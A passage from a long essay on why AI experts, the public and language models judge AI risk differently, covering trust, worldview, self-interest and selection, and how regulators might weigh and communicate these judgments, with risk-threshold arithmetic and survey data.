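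The second possibility is more promising. In *Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000), 91 people rated the risks and benefits of 25 hazards, and said how much they knew about each one and how far they trusted the authorities managing it. Trust correlated strongly with judged risk and benefit for hazards people knew little about, but not significantly for hazards they knew well. This makes sense, because someone who can't inspect a reactor has to rely on the people who run it. Controlling for trust also weakened the inverse relationship between judged risk and benefit, so trust may account for some of what looks like the affect heuristic.

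If AI follows the same pattern, distrust of companies will raise the public's risk judgments but have little effect on experts', even though both groups distrust companies about equally. The Pew figures loosely fit this. University experts were much more likely than industry experts to lack confidence in companies (60% against 39%), but they were only 8 points less optimistic about AI. Two averages are weak evidence, and a better test would use individual answers to correlate trust with expected impact separately for experts and the public.

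An experiment with an AI system, reported in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, gives some support. In it, 1,256 people judged how risky it would be to follow an AI adviser's financial recommendation. When people with little financial knowledge saw the adviser as more human, they trusted its competence more, and the advice seemed less risky to them. Among people with a lot of financial knowledge, a more human adviser made the advice seem riskier. But someone can know a lot about finance and very little about AI, so this doesn't show how AI experts would react.

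Sjöberg thinks researchers have overrated trust in organisations, which in his analysis has only a marginal influence on risk judgments compared with trust in the science itself. A person can believe that a company is honest and still doubt that anyone there understands its models. A survey on AI should therefore ask separately whether companies will tell the truth about dangers and whether scientists know enough to find them. Either answer could also result from the risk judgment, since people who think AI is dangerous have a reason to distrust those who make it.

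### Values and political worldview

In US surveys, men tend to judge risks to be lower than women do, and white people tend to judge them lower than people of colour do. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* calls this the "white male effect". Earlier research had traced most of it to about 30% of white men, who judged risks to be extremely low. The other 70% of white men differed little from everyone else, which makes a biological explanation unlikely.

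In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), Kahan, Braman and colleagues explain the effect by cultural cognition, the idea that people accept or dismiss claims of danger in ways that support their preferred kind of society. Hierarchical people, unlike egalitarian people, think that rank and social roles should determine who gets what. Individualists expect everyone to fend for themselves, while solidarists expect people to depend on one another. When someone calls guns or industry dangerous, men whose standing depends on such things have a motive to disbelieve it. The paper's published version, *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007), describes this as protecting an identity. In a telephone survey of 1,800 Americans about environmental, gun and abortion risks, sex and race influenced risk judgments only in combination with worldview.

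On this theory, individualists should dismiss warnings about AI, because the warnings justify regulating business, and egalitarians should accept them. YouGov's September 2026 poll fits the theory, as liberals were more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Castelo and Ward's 2021 results don't fit, as social conservatives saw more risk, although social conservatism explained only 5% of the variance in the perceived risk of driverless cars and 2% for AI diagnosis. Perhaps AI became a partisan issue only after 2021. But since the theory can be made to fit both results after the fact, neither counts as a successful prediction.

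A fairer test would fix the prediction in advance. Everyone would read the same account of how AI might escape human control, but half would read a version that ends by recommending strict government rules, and half a version that ends by recommending that private firms compete to sell safety technology. If individualists find the danger more believable in the second version, their worldview is influencing their belief about the risk, because both versions contain the same evidence.

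Values may explain more about policy than about probability. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024, about whether AI will ever have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Their forecasts were close:

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that such AI exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
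| Median probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agree | 41% agree |
| Governments should regulate it immediately | 41% agree | 66% agree |

Different beliefs about timelines can't explain the disagreement over policy, but other beliefs could. For example, 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers thought that AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them. Different values are the most likely reason for the rest of the disagreement, but researchers also have a career interest in being allowed to build AI.

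### Gains, harms and control

People who expect to profit from a technology have a reason to play down its risks. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 76% of experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, and 15% expected the opposite. Among the public, 24% expected benefit and 43% expected harm. This gap is about as large as any between the two groups, but it doesn't show that self-interest is why they judge the risks differently, because people who like AI for other reasons will also expect to benefit from it.

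A proper test needs a measure of people's stake in AI that doesn't depend on their opinions, such as whether they own shares in AI companies or how much of their job AI can already do. Employer is a crude substitute, and we saw that it makes a difference of only 8 points among experts. But university experts have a stake too, since their grants and job prospects also depend on AI.

How much harm people expect depends partly on how much power they feel they have. Women and African Americans feel less politically empowered than white men, so they may feel more exposed to dangers in general. Kahan and colleagues cite Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) for evidence that these feelings play a role in risk judgments, but that sex and race still predict those judgments after accounting for the feelings.

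A related explanation is control over exposure, which the psychometric scales treat as part of dread. Among the US public, 59% felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 46% of experts. The gap fits this explanation but is not large. More than half of each group wanted more control. Experts at universities wanted it more often than those in companies (61% against 50%), although they were no more likely to feel they lacked it. They were also the ones who distrusted companies, so a wish for more control may partly express distrust. An experiment could separate control from distrust by offering half the participants a simple way to opt out of an AI system, with the same company running the system for everyone.

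### Who becomes an expert

The experts in the Pew survey were 74% men and 21% women. Half were Asian, 86% had postgraduate training, and 40% were still students. Such a group might judge the risks of AI differently from the public even if none of its members had studied AI. Kahan and colleagues note that men and women judge risks differently even among scientists who specialise in risk assessment, and that in some studies Asian American men rated technology risks about as low as white men did.

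Income could matter too, because someone with savings and a sought-after degree has less to fear from losing a job. I know of no comparison of experts and the public on AI that adjusts for income.

Prior enthusiasm is harder to test for, because researchers usually survey experts after they have chosen their career. If optimists are drawn to AI, new AI students should already be more optimistic than other students. If training or pay creates the optimism, the difference should start small and grow. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to survey students in their first year and follow them for several years. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) reports on 139 students at a single point in time. Those in computer science and data science scored higher than others on explicit awareness of AI risks, but the three groups' ratings of risks in concrete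 scenarios didn't differ significantly. These results don't suggest that the field attracts students who are unusually unconcerned about risk, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

### When the warnings come from the developers

These explanations mostly don't cover how judgments of risk change. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework that does, called the social amplification of risk. Information about an accident or a discovery passes through scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, any of whom can make the risk seem larger by dramatising the information or smaller by ignoring it. People then respond, for example by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and their response becomes news too. The framework describes past scares better than it predicts new ones.

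Media amplification of a risk usually starts with experts who consider the risk small and a public that hears about it from more alarmist sources. AI doesn't fit this pattern, because some of the loudest warnings come from the companies that build it. If the media had amplified the companies' warnings of September 2026, US concern about AI should have risen sharply, but the polls that repeated earlier questions showed no clear increase.

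Perhaps people discounted the warnings because they distrusted whoever gave them. A company that warns against its own product seems to be speaking against its interest, which should make it more believable, but it is also telling investors how powerful the product is. An experiment could attribute the same warning to a company's chief executive, a university scientist or a government agency, while a fourth group reads no warning. If people's views change least when the warning comes from the chief executive, distrust is reducing its effect.

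If amplification contributes to the gap, heavy coverage should move the public's estimates more than those of experts, who can read the technical reports themselves. The public's estimates should then drift back as coverage fades. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys both groups repeatedly, so it could test this after the next incident.

### A procedure for diagnosis

The cheapest checks should come first, because they may remove the gap that the expensive ones would explain.

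Both groups should get the same question wording and answer options in the same weeks, as they did in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. If their answers no longer differ, there is no gap to explain.

**Adjust for demographics.** Here is an example with invented numbers for the share of each group that is very worried about AI:

| Invented figures | Men | Women | Men in the group | Whole group |
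|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Experts | 30% | 55% | 80% | 35% |

The raw gap is 15 points. If half the experts were women, the experts' figure would be 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 55 = 42.5%, and the gap would shrink to 7.5 points. By this calculation, half the gap came from the different mix of men and women. Giving the public the experts' mix instead makes the public's figure 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44% and leaves a gap of 9 points. The results differ because the gap is larger among men than among women. Both calculations are legitimate, so an analyst should choose one in advance or report both.

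Adjustment also makes the estimate less precise. If there were 200 experts in this example, only 40 would be women, but their answers would count for half the result after adjustment. The margin of error on the experts' adjusted figure would be about 8.5 points, larger than the remaining gap of 7.5 points, so the true gap could be zero.

Differences in sex and race, even added together, seem to explain less than half of the gap between experts and the public. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the public. If both groups had equal numbers of men and women, the gap would be 32.5 points (49.5 − 17) instead of 39. If both had the experts' mix of men and women, it would be about 37. Race might matter about as much as sex, because 31% of English-speaking Asian adults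 in the public expected a positive impact, compared with 15% of white adults. Giving the public the experts' racial mix would raise its figure from 17% to about 24%. These are rough calculations from published percentages, and the effects of sex and race may overlap.

**Researchers can compare members of the public by knowledge and trust.** A short factual quiz measures knowledge better than asking people how much they know, since confident people may overrate themselves. Splitting the sample by high or low knowledge and high or low trust gives four groups. If knowledge explains the gap, the judgments of both well-informed groups should be close to those of the experts. If Siegrist and Cvetkovich are right, trust should make a large difference among the poorly informed and little among the well informed. If even the best-informed lay people's judgments are far from the experts', selection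 or interest becomes a more likely explanation.

Trust shouldn't go into the same adjustment as sex and age because, unlike them, it can fall when people worry about AI. Adjusting for it would then hide part of the gap that needs explaining.

Experts and lay people may picture different things when a question leaves out the details, and an experiment can test this. Researchers could describe an AI system that assigns hospital beds and vary four details: whether the description explains how the system works, who runs it, who keeps the savings, and whether patients can opt out. With two versions of each detail there are 16 descriptions, and each participant gets one at random. If the gap between the two groups' risk judgments closes in the descriptions where patients keep the savings, the groups had probably been making different assumptions about who gains.

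The design is efficient because every participant helps to test all four details. If risk ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, then 200 experts and 2,000 members of the public are enough to detect a detail that changes the gap by about 10 points. Sex and prior enthusiasm can't be assigned at random, so evidence about their effects has to come from the earlier steps and the study of students.

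### Which explanations can apply to a model

The table shows how strong the evidence is for each explanation of why risk judgments differ. Almost nobody has tested these explanations on differences between people and AI systems.

| Explanation | Public and experts | Public and models | Experts and models | Can it apply to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and familiarity | Mixed, and more knowledge sometimes goes with more worry | Untested | Weak: models often cite surveys and experts | Yes, through training text |
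| Trust | Weak for the level of trust, moderate for how much people rely on it | Untested | Untested | Only as a pattern in its answers |
| Values and worldview | Moderate for policy, weak for probability | Untested | Untested | Yes, as leanings from training |
| Personal gain or harm | Suggestive, but cause and effect are unclear | Untested | Untested | No, though its developer has an interest |
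| Control over exposure | Weak | Untested | Untested | No |
| Selection by sex or income | Moderate for sex, explaining a small part of the gap; untested for income | Untested | Untested | No |
| Selection by enthusiasm | Plausible but untested | Untested | Untested | No, though developers select what it learns from |
| Social amplification | Weak | Untested | Untested | Yes, if news coverage enters its training text |

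A factor that affects only people can still help explain why their judgments differ from a model's. For example, if people rate AI as riskier because they can't avoid it, this raises the public's average rating. Researchers can test this without changing the model, by comparing its answer separately with the answers of people who feel in control and people who don't.

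## Deciding whose judgment counts in AI policy

A government that knows why experts and the public judge AI differently still has to decide which of them to follow. American lawyers and psychologists argued about the same problem in the 1990s and 2000s, over toxic waste, pesticides and terrorism. Some wanted to hand decisions to experts whom politicians couldn't easily overrule. Their critics replied that public fears often contain reasonable objections, which a democracy has no right to dismiss as errors. Neither side was considering a technology on which experts disagree as widely as they do about AI.

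### The case for expert judgment

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, made the best-known case for experts in the book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. He describes a circle in which people overestimate a risk and Congress responds with strict, inconsistent laws. Regulators then have to base their rules on uncertain science, which makes the rules look arbitrary. As a result, the public becomes more afraid and demands still stricter laws. Zubler's (1994) review of the book repeats some of Breyer's examples. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while one on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion per life. A sewage rule intended to save one life every five years would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year, because it encouraged incineration.

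Breyer wanted to break the circle with a small, prestigious group of civil servants who had worked in several agencies. They would be protected from day-to-day politics and would set priorities for the whole government. At Breyer's confirmation hearing, Senator Joe Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had anticipated the charge in the book, arguing that Congress and the public can control a few policy choices with published criteria more easily than many scattered decisions.

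*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) gives a psychological reason for caution about public demands. When a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. In one experiment, people would pay no more to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water when the risk was ten times higher. Elected politicians have strong incentives to respond to such fears, so Sunstein wants specialists with some insulation from politics to check that expensive rules address serious dangers. "Democratic governments should respond to people's reflective values, not to their blunders," Sunstein writes. But officials shouldn't ignore the public either, because fear is itself a harm. If information doesn't calm people and a cheap safety measure would, Sunstein thinks the government should adopt it.

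These arguments are strongest where experts know the size of a risk and roughly agree on it. But AI researchers' estimates differ so much that the conclusion of Breyer's group would depend largely on who was chosen for it. The public also considers an AI-driven disaster by 2050 less likely than experts do, so a government that deferred to experts might regulate more strictly.

Many experts also have a financial stake. Breyer's civil servants would have worked for the government, but much of the knowledge about the most powerful models belongs to employees of the companies that sell them. Their stake is a good reason not to let them decide, even though it doesn't make their estimates wrong. A regulator can demand a company's test results and ask people without a stake to interpret them. *From Technocrat to Democrat* (Sunstein, 2014) describes how Breyer, as a judge, usually deferred to agencies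 but expected them to give reasons for their decisions in return. An AI agency could provide this further safeguard by publishing the full range of expert estimates and explaining why it relied on some more than others.

Sunstein also allows an exception that could cover the worst AI risks. If nobody can put a probability on an outcome, people who focus on the worst case aren't neglecting probability, and it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A loss of control over AI may be such a case, since there is no accident record to calculate from. The public's focus on the worst case may therefore be rational, but the rule gives governments little guidance when every option has a terrible worst case. Halting AI, for example, might leave the world without a treatment for the next pandemic.

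An insulated expert body may be politically unrealistic anyway. *Reforming Risk Regulation* (2016) concludes that most reform proposals conflict with democratic responsiveness, the principle that matters most to elected officials when they design programmes. According to the paper, the only plausible way to make policy more coherent is to give agencies more resources, so they have more control over which risks get public attention.

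### What a death count leaves out

Experts often equate risk with the expected number of deaths. Slovic, in *The Psychology of risk*, points out that even counting deaths requires a value judgment. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by deaths per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal might prefer the first measure and a union leader the second. Measuring the risks of AI involves similar choices. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in a smaller share of conversations each year, but the number of conversations grows faster than that share falls. The risk per conversation then falls while the number of people harmed rises, and expertise in machine learning can't settle which of these measures should count.

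The research that Slovic and Fischhoff began in the 1970s showed that lay people care about features of a hazard that a death count leaves out. Slovic argues that many of these are legitimate grounds for policy. One is whether the people at risk consented to it. A passenger in a driverless taxi has accepted some risk, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it hasn't, and an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI. Another is the potential for catastrophe. Slovic asks whether the deaths of 50 passengers in separate car accidents are equivalent to the deaths of 50 in one plane crash. Someone who thinks the crash is worse could point to the effect on a town of losing 50 people in a day. This reason is stronger for extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

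Fairness is a third concern, and *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, gives an example. Chester, Pennsylvania, had a largely poor and African American population and already contained two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and several contaminated sites when somebody proposed a soil-cleaning plant there. State officials planned to estimate how much risk the new plant would add. Residents objected that their city already bore more than its share, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency agreed to assess pollution in Chester as a whole. The residents could show that the state's question was too narrow without finding a mistake in its method.

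Slovic goes further and says that although dangers are real, there is no such thing as "real risk", because every estimate depends on assumptions and judgment. Even if he is right, some estimates are better than others. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus is a factual question that tests can help answer. Having legitimate concerns about consent and catastrophe also doesn't make the public better than researchers at estimating the chance of extinction.

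### Values or mistakes?

In the 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argued again for insulated experts. The Cultural Cognition Project's retrospective *Key Insight* (2016) says the book attributed public conflict over risk to people's reliance on quick, intuitive thinking. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected that Sunstein had left out cultural cognition, which they thought also helps to explain why experts disagree. If a fear of nuclear power expresses a dislike of large, remote corporations, an expert who dismisses it after a cost-benefit analysis may have corrected a factual error, but has also excluded a view about how society should be organised.

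In their rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such perceptions as failures of reasoning. But Kahan and colleagues had earlier conceded that Sunstein's plan has a good defence. If disputes about risk are about whose way of life the law should endorse, a dry expert procedure may avoid conflict by leaving that question out. They would prefer procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews, but they say these are difficult to devise.

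The evidence on AI supports part of their argument, since values seem to explain more of the disagreement about policy than about probabilities. But when people's values influence their factual beliefs, acting on those beliefs can be a poor way to respect their values. Suppose people who distrust large companies say AI will cause blackouts, but engineers find the grid can cope. Stricter rules for power stations wouldn't reduce corporate power, but competition law might. Officials therefore need to ask people what they object to, as well as how risky they think AI is. Even then, respecting people's worldviews won't settle which law to pass when liberals and conservatives want opposite ones.

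### Splitting a release decision into facts and values

Suppose a company asks a regulator to approve the release of a powerful model. The decision involves several questions, and different people can claim that their judgment should count on each.

| Question | Fact or value? | Who has standing |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help a novice make a dangerous virus? | Fact | Biologists and independent testers, using the company's data |
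| How likely are its safeguards to fail within a year? | Fact, with much guesswork | Security experts and forecasters with a good record |
| Which harms should the assessment cover? | Mostly value | The public, including people who won't use the model |
| Who would gain, and who would bear the risk? | Fact | Economists and the groups affected |
| Is that distribution fair? | Value | The public and its representatives |
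| What chance of disaster is acceptable, given the benefits? | Value | Elected representatives, after consulting the public |
| Who has to prove their case if the tests are inconclusive? | Value | The legislature |

Experts also have a say on the value questions, but only as citizens. Lay people can also know relevant facts. A nurse, for example, may know better than a programmer how a tired doctor will respond to a model's advice.

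Clahsen and colleagues credit a 1983 report by the National Research Council with popularising this division between risk assessment and risk management. They also show how much value judgments can affect policy. The United States sets a separate limit for each pesticide in drinking water, based on toxicology and a cost-benefit analysis. The European Union applies the same limit, 0.1 micrograms per litre, to almost all of them as a stand-in for zero. Toxicologists can say what a given dose does to the body, but their expertise can't determine which of these policies is right.

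The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice. A tester who decides whether an ambiguous result counts as a pass is also deciding whether it would be worse to release a dangerous model or block a safe one. Clahsen and colleagues describe a typology in which advisers range from "scientific absolutists", who want a high level of certainty before they support action against even the most serious dangers, to "environmental absolutists", who would act on much weaker evidence. Two advisers could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to release the model. A regulator can reduce the confusion by asking advisers to say whether they are answering a factual question, setting out the options or arguing for one of them.

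### What standing a model's answer has

An AI model has no standing to decide questions of value. It isn't a citizen, and the company that trained it may have an interest in approval. Some researchers expect future AI systems to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. That would be a reason to consider their welfare, but it wouldn't entitle them to decide what risks people must accept.

On the factual questions, a model's answer can count as evidence if the model has been accurate on similar questions with known answers. Models have no such track record on the extinction question, and their answers are so uniform that a regulator shouldn't treat 241 of them as 241 separate opinions. Testing what a model can do also gives better evidence than asking it. Models are more useful for work that people can check, such as sorting thousands of public comments or looking for gaps in a company's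 safety argument.

### One in a million and one in a thousand

A calculation can show which disagreements about probability would change a decision. Many regulators treat an annual risk of death near one in a million as negligible and one in a thousand as intolerable. Between these limits, they usually want the risk reduced until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

The 2023 extinction question has no time frame, so the calculation assumes that the estimates refer to the next 100 years and that the risk is the same every year. If p is the probability of extinction over the century and h is the annual risk, then (1 − h)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − p. For small probabilities, h is close to p ÷ 100.

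| Probability over 100 years | What it represents | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Upper limit of a negligible risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | A sceptic's estimate | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | Researchers' median | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 9.5% | Lower limit of an intolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Language models' median | About 1 in 950 |
| 16.2% | Researchers' mean | About 1 in 570 |

The sceptic's estimate and the median researcher's differ by a factor of 50, but both fall between the limits and would lead to the same kind of regulation. The models' median is only twice the researchers' median, but it is just above the upper limit. The researchers' mean is also above that limit, so the choice between mean and median can change which kind of regulation their answers support. Justifying no regulation would require a risk estimate below 0.01% over the century, which is far below the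 median of any group in these surveys.

The upper limit is itself a value judgment. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses 1 in 1,000 a year for workers but 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public exposed to a risk that others impose. The stricter limit corresponds to about 1% over a century, which makes risks of 5% and 10% both intolerable. Whether the risk is tolerable then depends on the disagreement between the sceptic and the researchers, and the one between the researchers and the models no longer affects the answer.

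The same agency considers it intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. The public's estimate of a 35% chance of an AI-driven disaster by 2050 is equivalent to about 1 in 55 a year, and the experts' 62% to about 1 in 25. The comparison is rough, because the survey question covered all AI and also counted a $100 billion loss without deaths. But the estimates are about 90 and 200 times the limit, so the difference between the two groups would matter only if correcting for these mismatches lowered the estimates by a very large factor.

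This arithmetic is open to serious objections. The 100-year period is arbitrary, and if the researchers were thinking of the next 50 years, their 5% would be slightly over the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. The risk may also be concentrated in a few years, perhaps soon after AI surpasses people at most tasks, and a constant annual rate hides this. Besides extinction, the question covers permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, so the result isn't strictly a risk of death.

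The limits are also meant for risks to individuals. If 100 workers each face an independent annual risk of death of 1 in 2,000, about one will die every 20 years. An annual extinction risk of 1 in 2,000 gives each person the same chance of dying, but extinction would kill everyone at once and prevent any future generations. This suggests that the limit for extinction should be much stricter.

The possible benefits of AI are a reason to accept more risk. About 1 in 130 people in the world dies each year, so a person who cared only about their own survival might accept an AI that added a 1 in 2,000 risk of death if it reduced other deaths by about 7%. They would also be choosing for people who disagree and people not yet born.

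A regulator also rarely decides about AI as a whole. If a 5% risk were spread evenly over 500 models, each would add only about 0.01 percentage points, and a regulator that judged them one at a time might approve them all. The residents of Chester objected to a state assessment on the same grounds, that it looked only at the added risk.

Finally, survey estimates may be too imprecise to compare with limits like these. In the experiment with the "1 in X" format, estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, enough to take 5% far below the negligible limit. This arithmetic is therefore more useful to a regulator for deciding which disagreements need more research than for classifying the risk of extinction.

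### Procedures that combine judgments

In a 1996 report, the National Research Council recommended that agencies combine analysis with deliberation and involve the people affected from the beginning. The National Academies use a case from California in the early 1990s to show what happens when agencies consult people only about a finished analysis. The state was spraying the insecticide malathion against the Mediterranean fruit fly, and the official debate was about how much residents might be exposed to. Some critics thought the fly had already settled permanently in the state, an objection that more precise exposure estimates wouldn't have answered. If they were right, spraying couldn't eradicate the fly, and the choice was really between spraying and biological pest control.

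Deliberation about releasing an AI model would start with the list of options. A company might offer only two, releasing the model or withholding it, while hospitals might suggest access for medical research and a consumer group might ask for a six-month delay. The participants would then agree on which harms to assess. Experts would estimate those harms for each option, and the participants would discuss whether the estimates answered their questions. This could take so long that a new model would be out of date before the discussion ended.

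Structured risk ranking gives citizens a more specific task. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Fischhoff, developed a method around 2000 in which experts describe each risk on a short sheet that covers expected deaths, catastrophic potential, uncertainty and the degree of control people have. Participants rank the risks alone, discuss them in a group and then rank them again. They also say how much weight each attribute should get, which lets researchers check whether the rankings fit the participants' stated values. Nobody appears to have published a full exercise of this kind on AI, but researchers could use the estimates from the Delphi study to fill in the sheets.

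Citizens' juries and assemblies bring together randomly selected people, who hear witnesses over several days and then make recommendations. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each considered whether accuracy or explanations mattered more when an AI system couldn't provide both. The juries preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important for recruitment and criminal justice. No expert could have derived this distinction from technical facts. The UK's data protection regulator drew on the juries' work in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

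Other exercises have had less effect on policy. In early 2024, a panel of 60 randomly selected people in Belgium made recommendations on AI in the European Union, but negotiators had already settled the main text of the EU's AI law in December 2023. Anthropic, an AI company, used a similar method in 2023, when it had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot and trained an experimental model on the result. This gave the public some influence over how a model behaves, but no say in whether to release it.

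A jury's conclusions can depend heavily on which witnesses it hears. The Harvard audience became more worried in a single session, and a jury that hears mostly alarmed or mostly reassuring speakers could shift too. Opposing groups should therefore choose the witnesses jointly. Juries are also better suited to questions like the British one than to estimating the probability of extinction.

Probabilities are usually estimated through expert elicitation. The organisers define an event precisely, choose experts by a published rule, collect their estimates separately, let them read one another's reasons and then ask again. Some also give experts test questions with known answers and put more weight on those who do well. But discussion doesn't guarantee agreement. In a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people with opposing views on AI risk spent weeks examining one another's arguments.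 One group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Spread over the remaining decades of the century, the first estimate is above both upper limits in the British rules and the second is below both. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

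### Similar forecasts, different policies

Groups can want different policies even when they expect similar futures. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the US public. Participants forecast the economy in 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress. They also estimated how six policies would affect growth and employment, and said which they supported.

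The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual economic growth of 2.5%. Disagreement within the groups was larger than the differences between them. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of about 4% a year. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

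Yet the groups disagreed about what the government should do. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers, 37.4% a universal basic income and only 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three. A government that followed the economists would leave out measures the public wants. Better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

Economists and the public may disagree about a job guarantee because they have different values. They may also disagree about the facts, with economists expecting more damage to growth than the public does. The survey could help separate these explanations because it asked about the effects of each policy as well as support for it. If economists and members of the public who expect the same effects still disagree about the policy, values or personal interests are more likely causes.

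Elected officials don't necessarily side with the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local politicians in 2022 and a similar number in 2023. Like the economists, most of them favoured retraining (76%), and 58% opposed a universal basic income. These answers predate the economic study by several years, so attitudes may have changed. Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations of AI's effects, but in 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate it.

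The same survey partly supports both sides of the debate about experts. Over half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they would need expert advice. But politicians with similar expectations wanted different laws, so the advice wouldn't determine which law to pass.

### Public judgment in AI law

Some laws on other risks explicitly mention public perceptions. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2021) was written to help implement one of them, a 2019 reform of EU food law. The reform requires officials to take account of the risk perceptions of all interested parties when they communicate about risks, but it doesn't oblige them to change a decision because people find a risk unacceptable.

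US law can even push agencies in the opposite direction. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the federal workplace safety agency had to show a "significant risk" before regulating a toxic substance, and the leading opinion measured significance by probability. Sunstein argues that an agency that neglects probability because the public does may be acting unlawfully. If Congress applied the same test to AI, a regulator could find it hard to act on a danger that experts consider serious but can't quantify.

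The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. This technical definition leaves out consent and fairness, although the Act also protects fundamental rights. The Act created a panel of independent scientists who can warn the authorities about dangerous models, and an advisory forum with members from industry, universities and civil society. Neither is a representative sample of the public. Nearly a thousand participants, mostly from organisations, could comment on the voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models. Under the code, each company first makes and justifies its own value judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which the authorities can then question.

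California's 2025 law on the most advanced models works similarly. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Members of the public can report safety incidents to the state, but no one has to ask them beforehand how much risk they would accept.

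The public influences these laws through elections and through polls that politicians read. Although a poll in which most people put safety first supports caution in general, it doesn't set a limit on risk. A legislature could set one itself after hearing from a citizens' assembly, and require independent testers to estimate whether a model's risk stays below it. Companies would still supply most of the evidence, but they would no longer choose the standard for judging it.

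## Communicating AI risk to people who judge it differently

A government that has decided how to handle an AI risk, or wants help deciding, has to explain the risk to people who may think it much larger or smaller than the government's own experts do. It first needs to choose whether to inform, persuade or consult them. Informing people means giving them what they need to make their own decision, and it succeeds if they understand the message, whatever they decide. Persuasion succeeds only if they adopt the government's view. Consultation asks for views that could still change the decision, so the government has to tell people which options are open.

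Writers on AI sometimes mix these aims. Brauner and colleagues want communication to bring public perception closer to experts' evaluations, which is persuasion. They also want it to be two-way, which could lead the experts to change their minds.

Informing people and persuading them can conflict. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 1,034 British adults each read one of two texts about a new nuclear power plant. The persuasive text used the British government's arguments for building it. The balanced text added costs, uncertainties, the quality of the evidence and corrections of common mistakes. Readers rated the balanced text slightly more trustworthy (4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale), but those who read the persuasive text were more in favour of the plant. In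 a larger experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, the two styles did equally well on trust and on willingness to get vaccinated. In both experiments, people who were sceptical of nuclear power or the vaccines trusted the balanced text more. A campaign group with a vote next week might still choose the persuasive text, but distrust would do more harm to a regulator that will be issuing warnings for years.

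Facts can't settle a disagreement about values, such as whether a few companies may impose a risk on everyone, and they may not persuade people who distrust the source. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, notes that suspicious readers adjust official estimates up or down to correct for the bias they expect. He adds that people who feel badly treated often argue about risk because they have legal standing to object to a risk but not to how they were treated. More information about the risk won't settle such a dispute.

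People who respond to public consultations are rarely typical of the public. When the European Food Safety Authority invited comments on the draft report by Maxim and colleagues, anyone could reply, but only 27 parties did. They made 220 comments and suggested 67 further references, which helped to improve the report but couldn't show what the public thought of it.

### The mental-models procedure

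Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for writing risk messages that starts from people's mental models, meaning their pictures of how something works. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, argue that a message should concentrate on what people need to know but don't already know. They say communicators often instead ask technical experts what the public should hear, then pass the draft around the office for approval.

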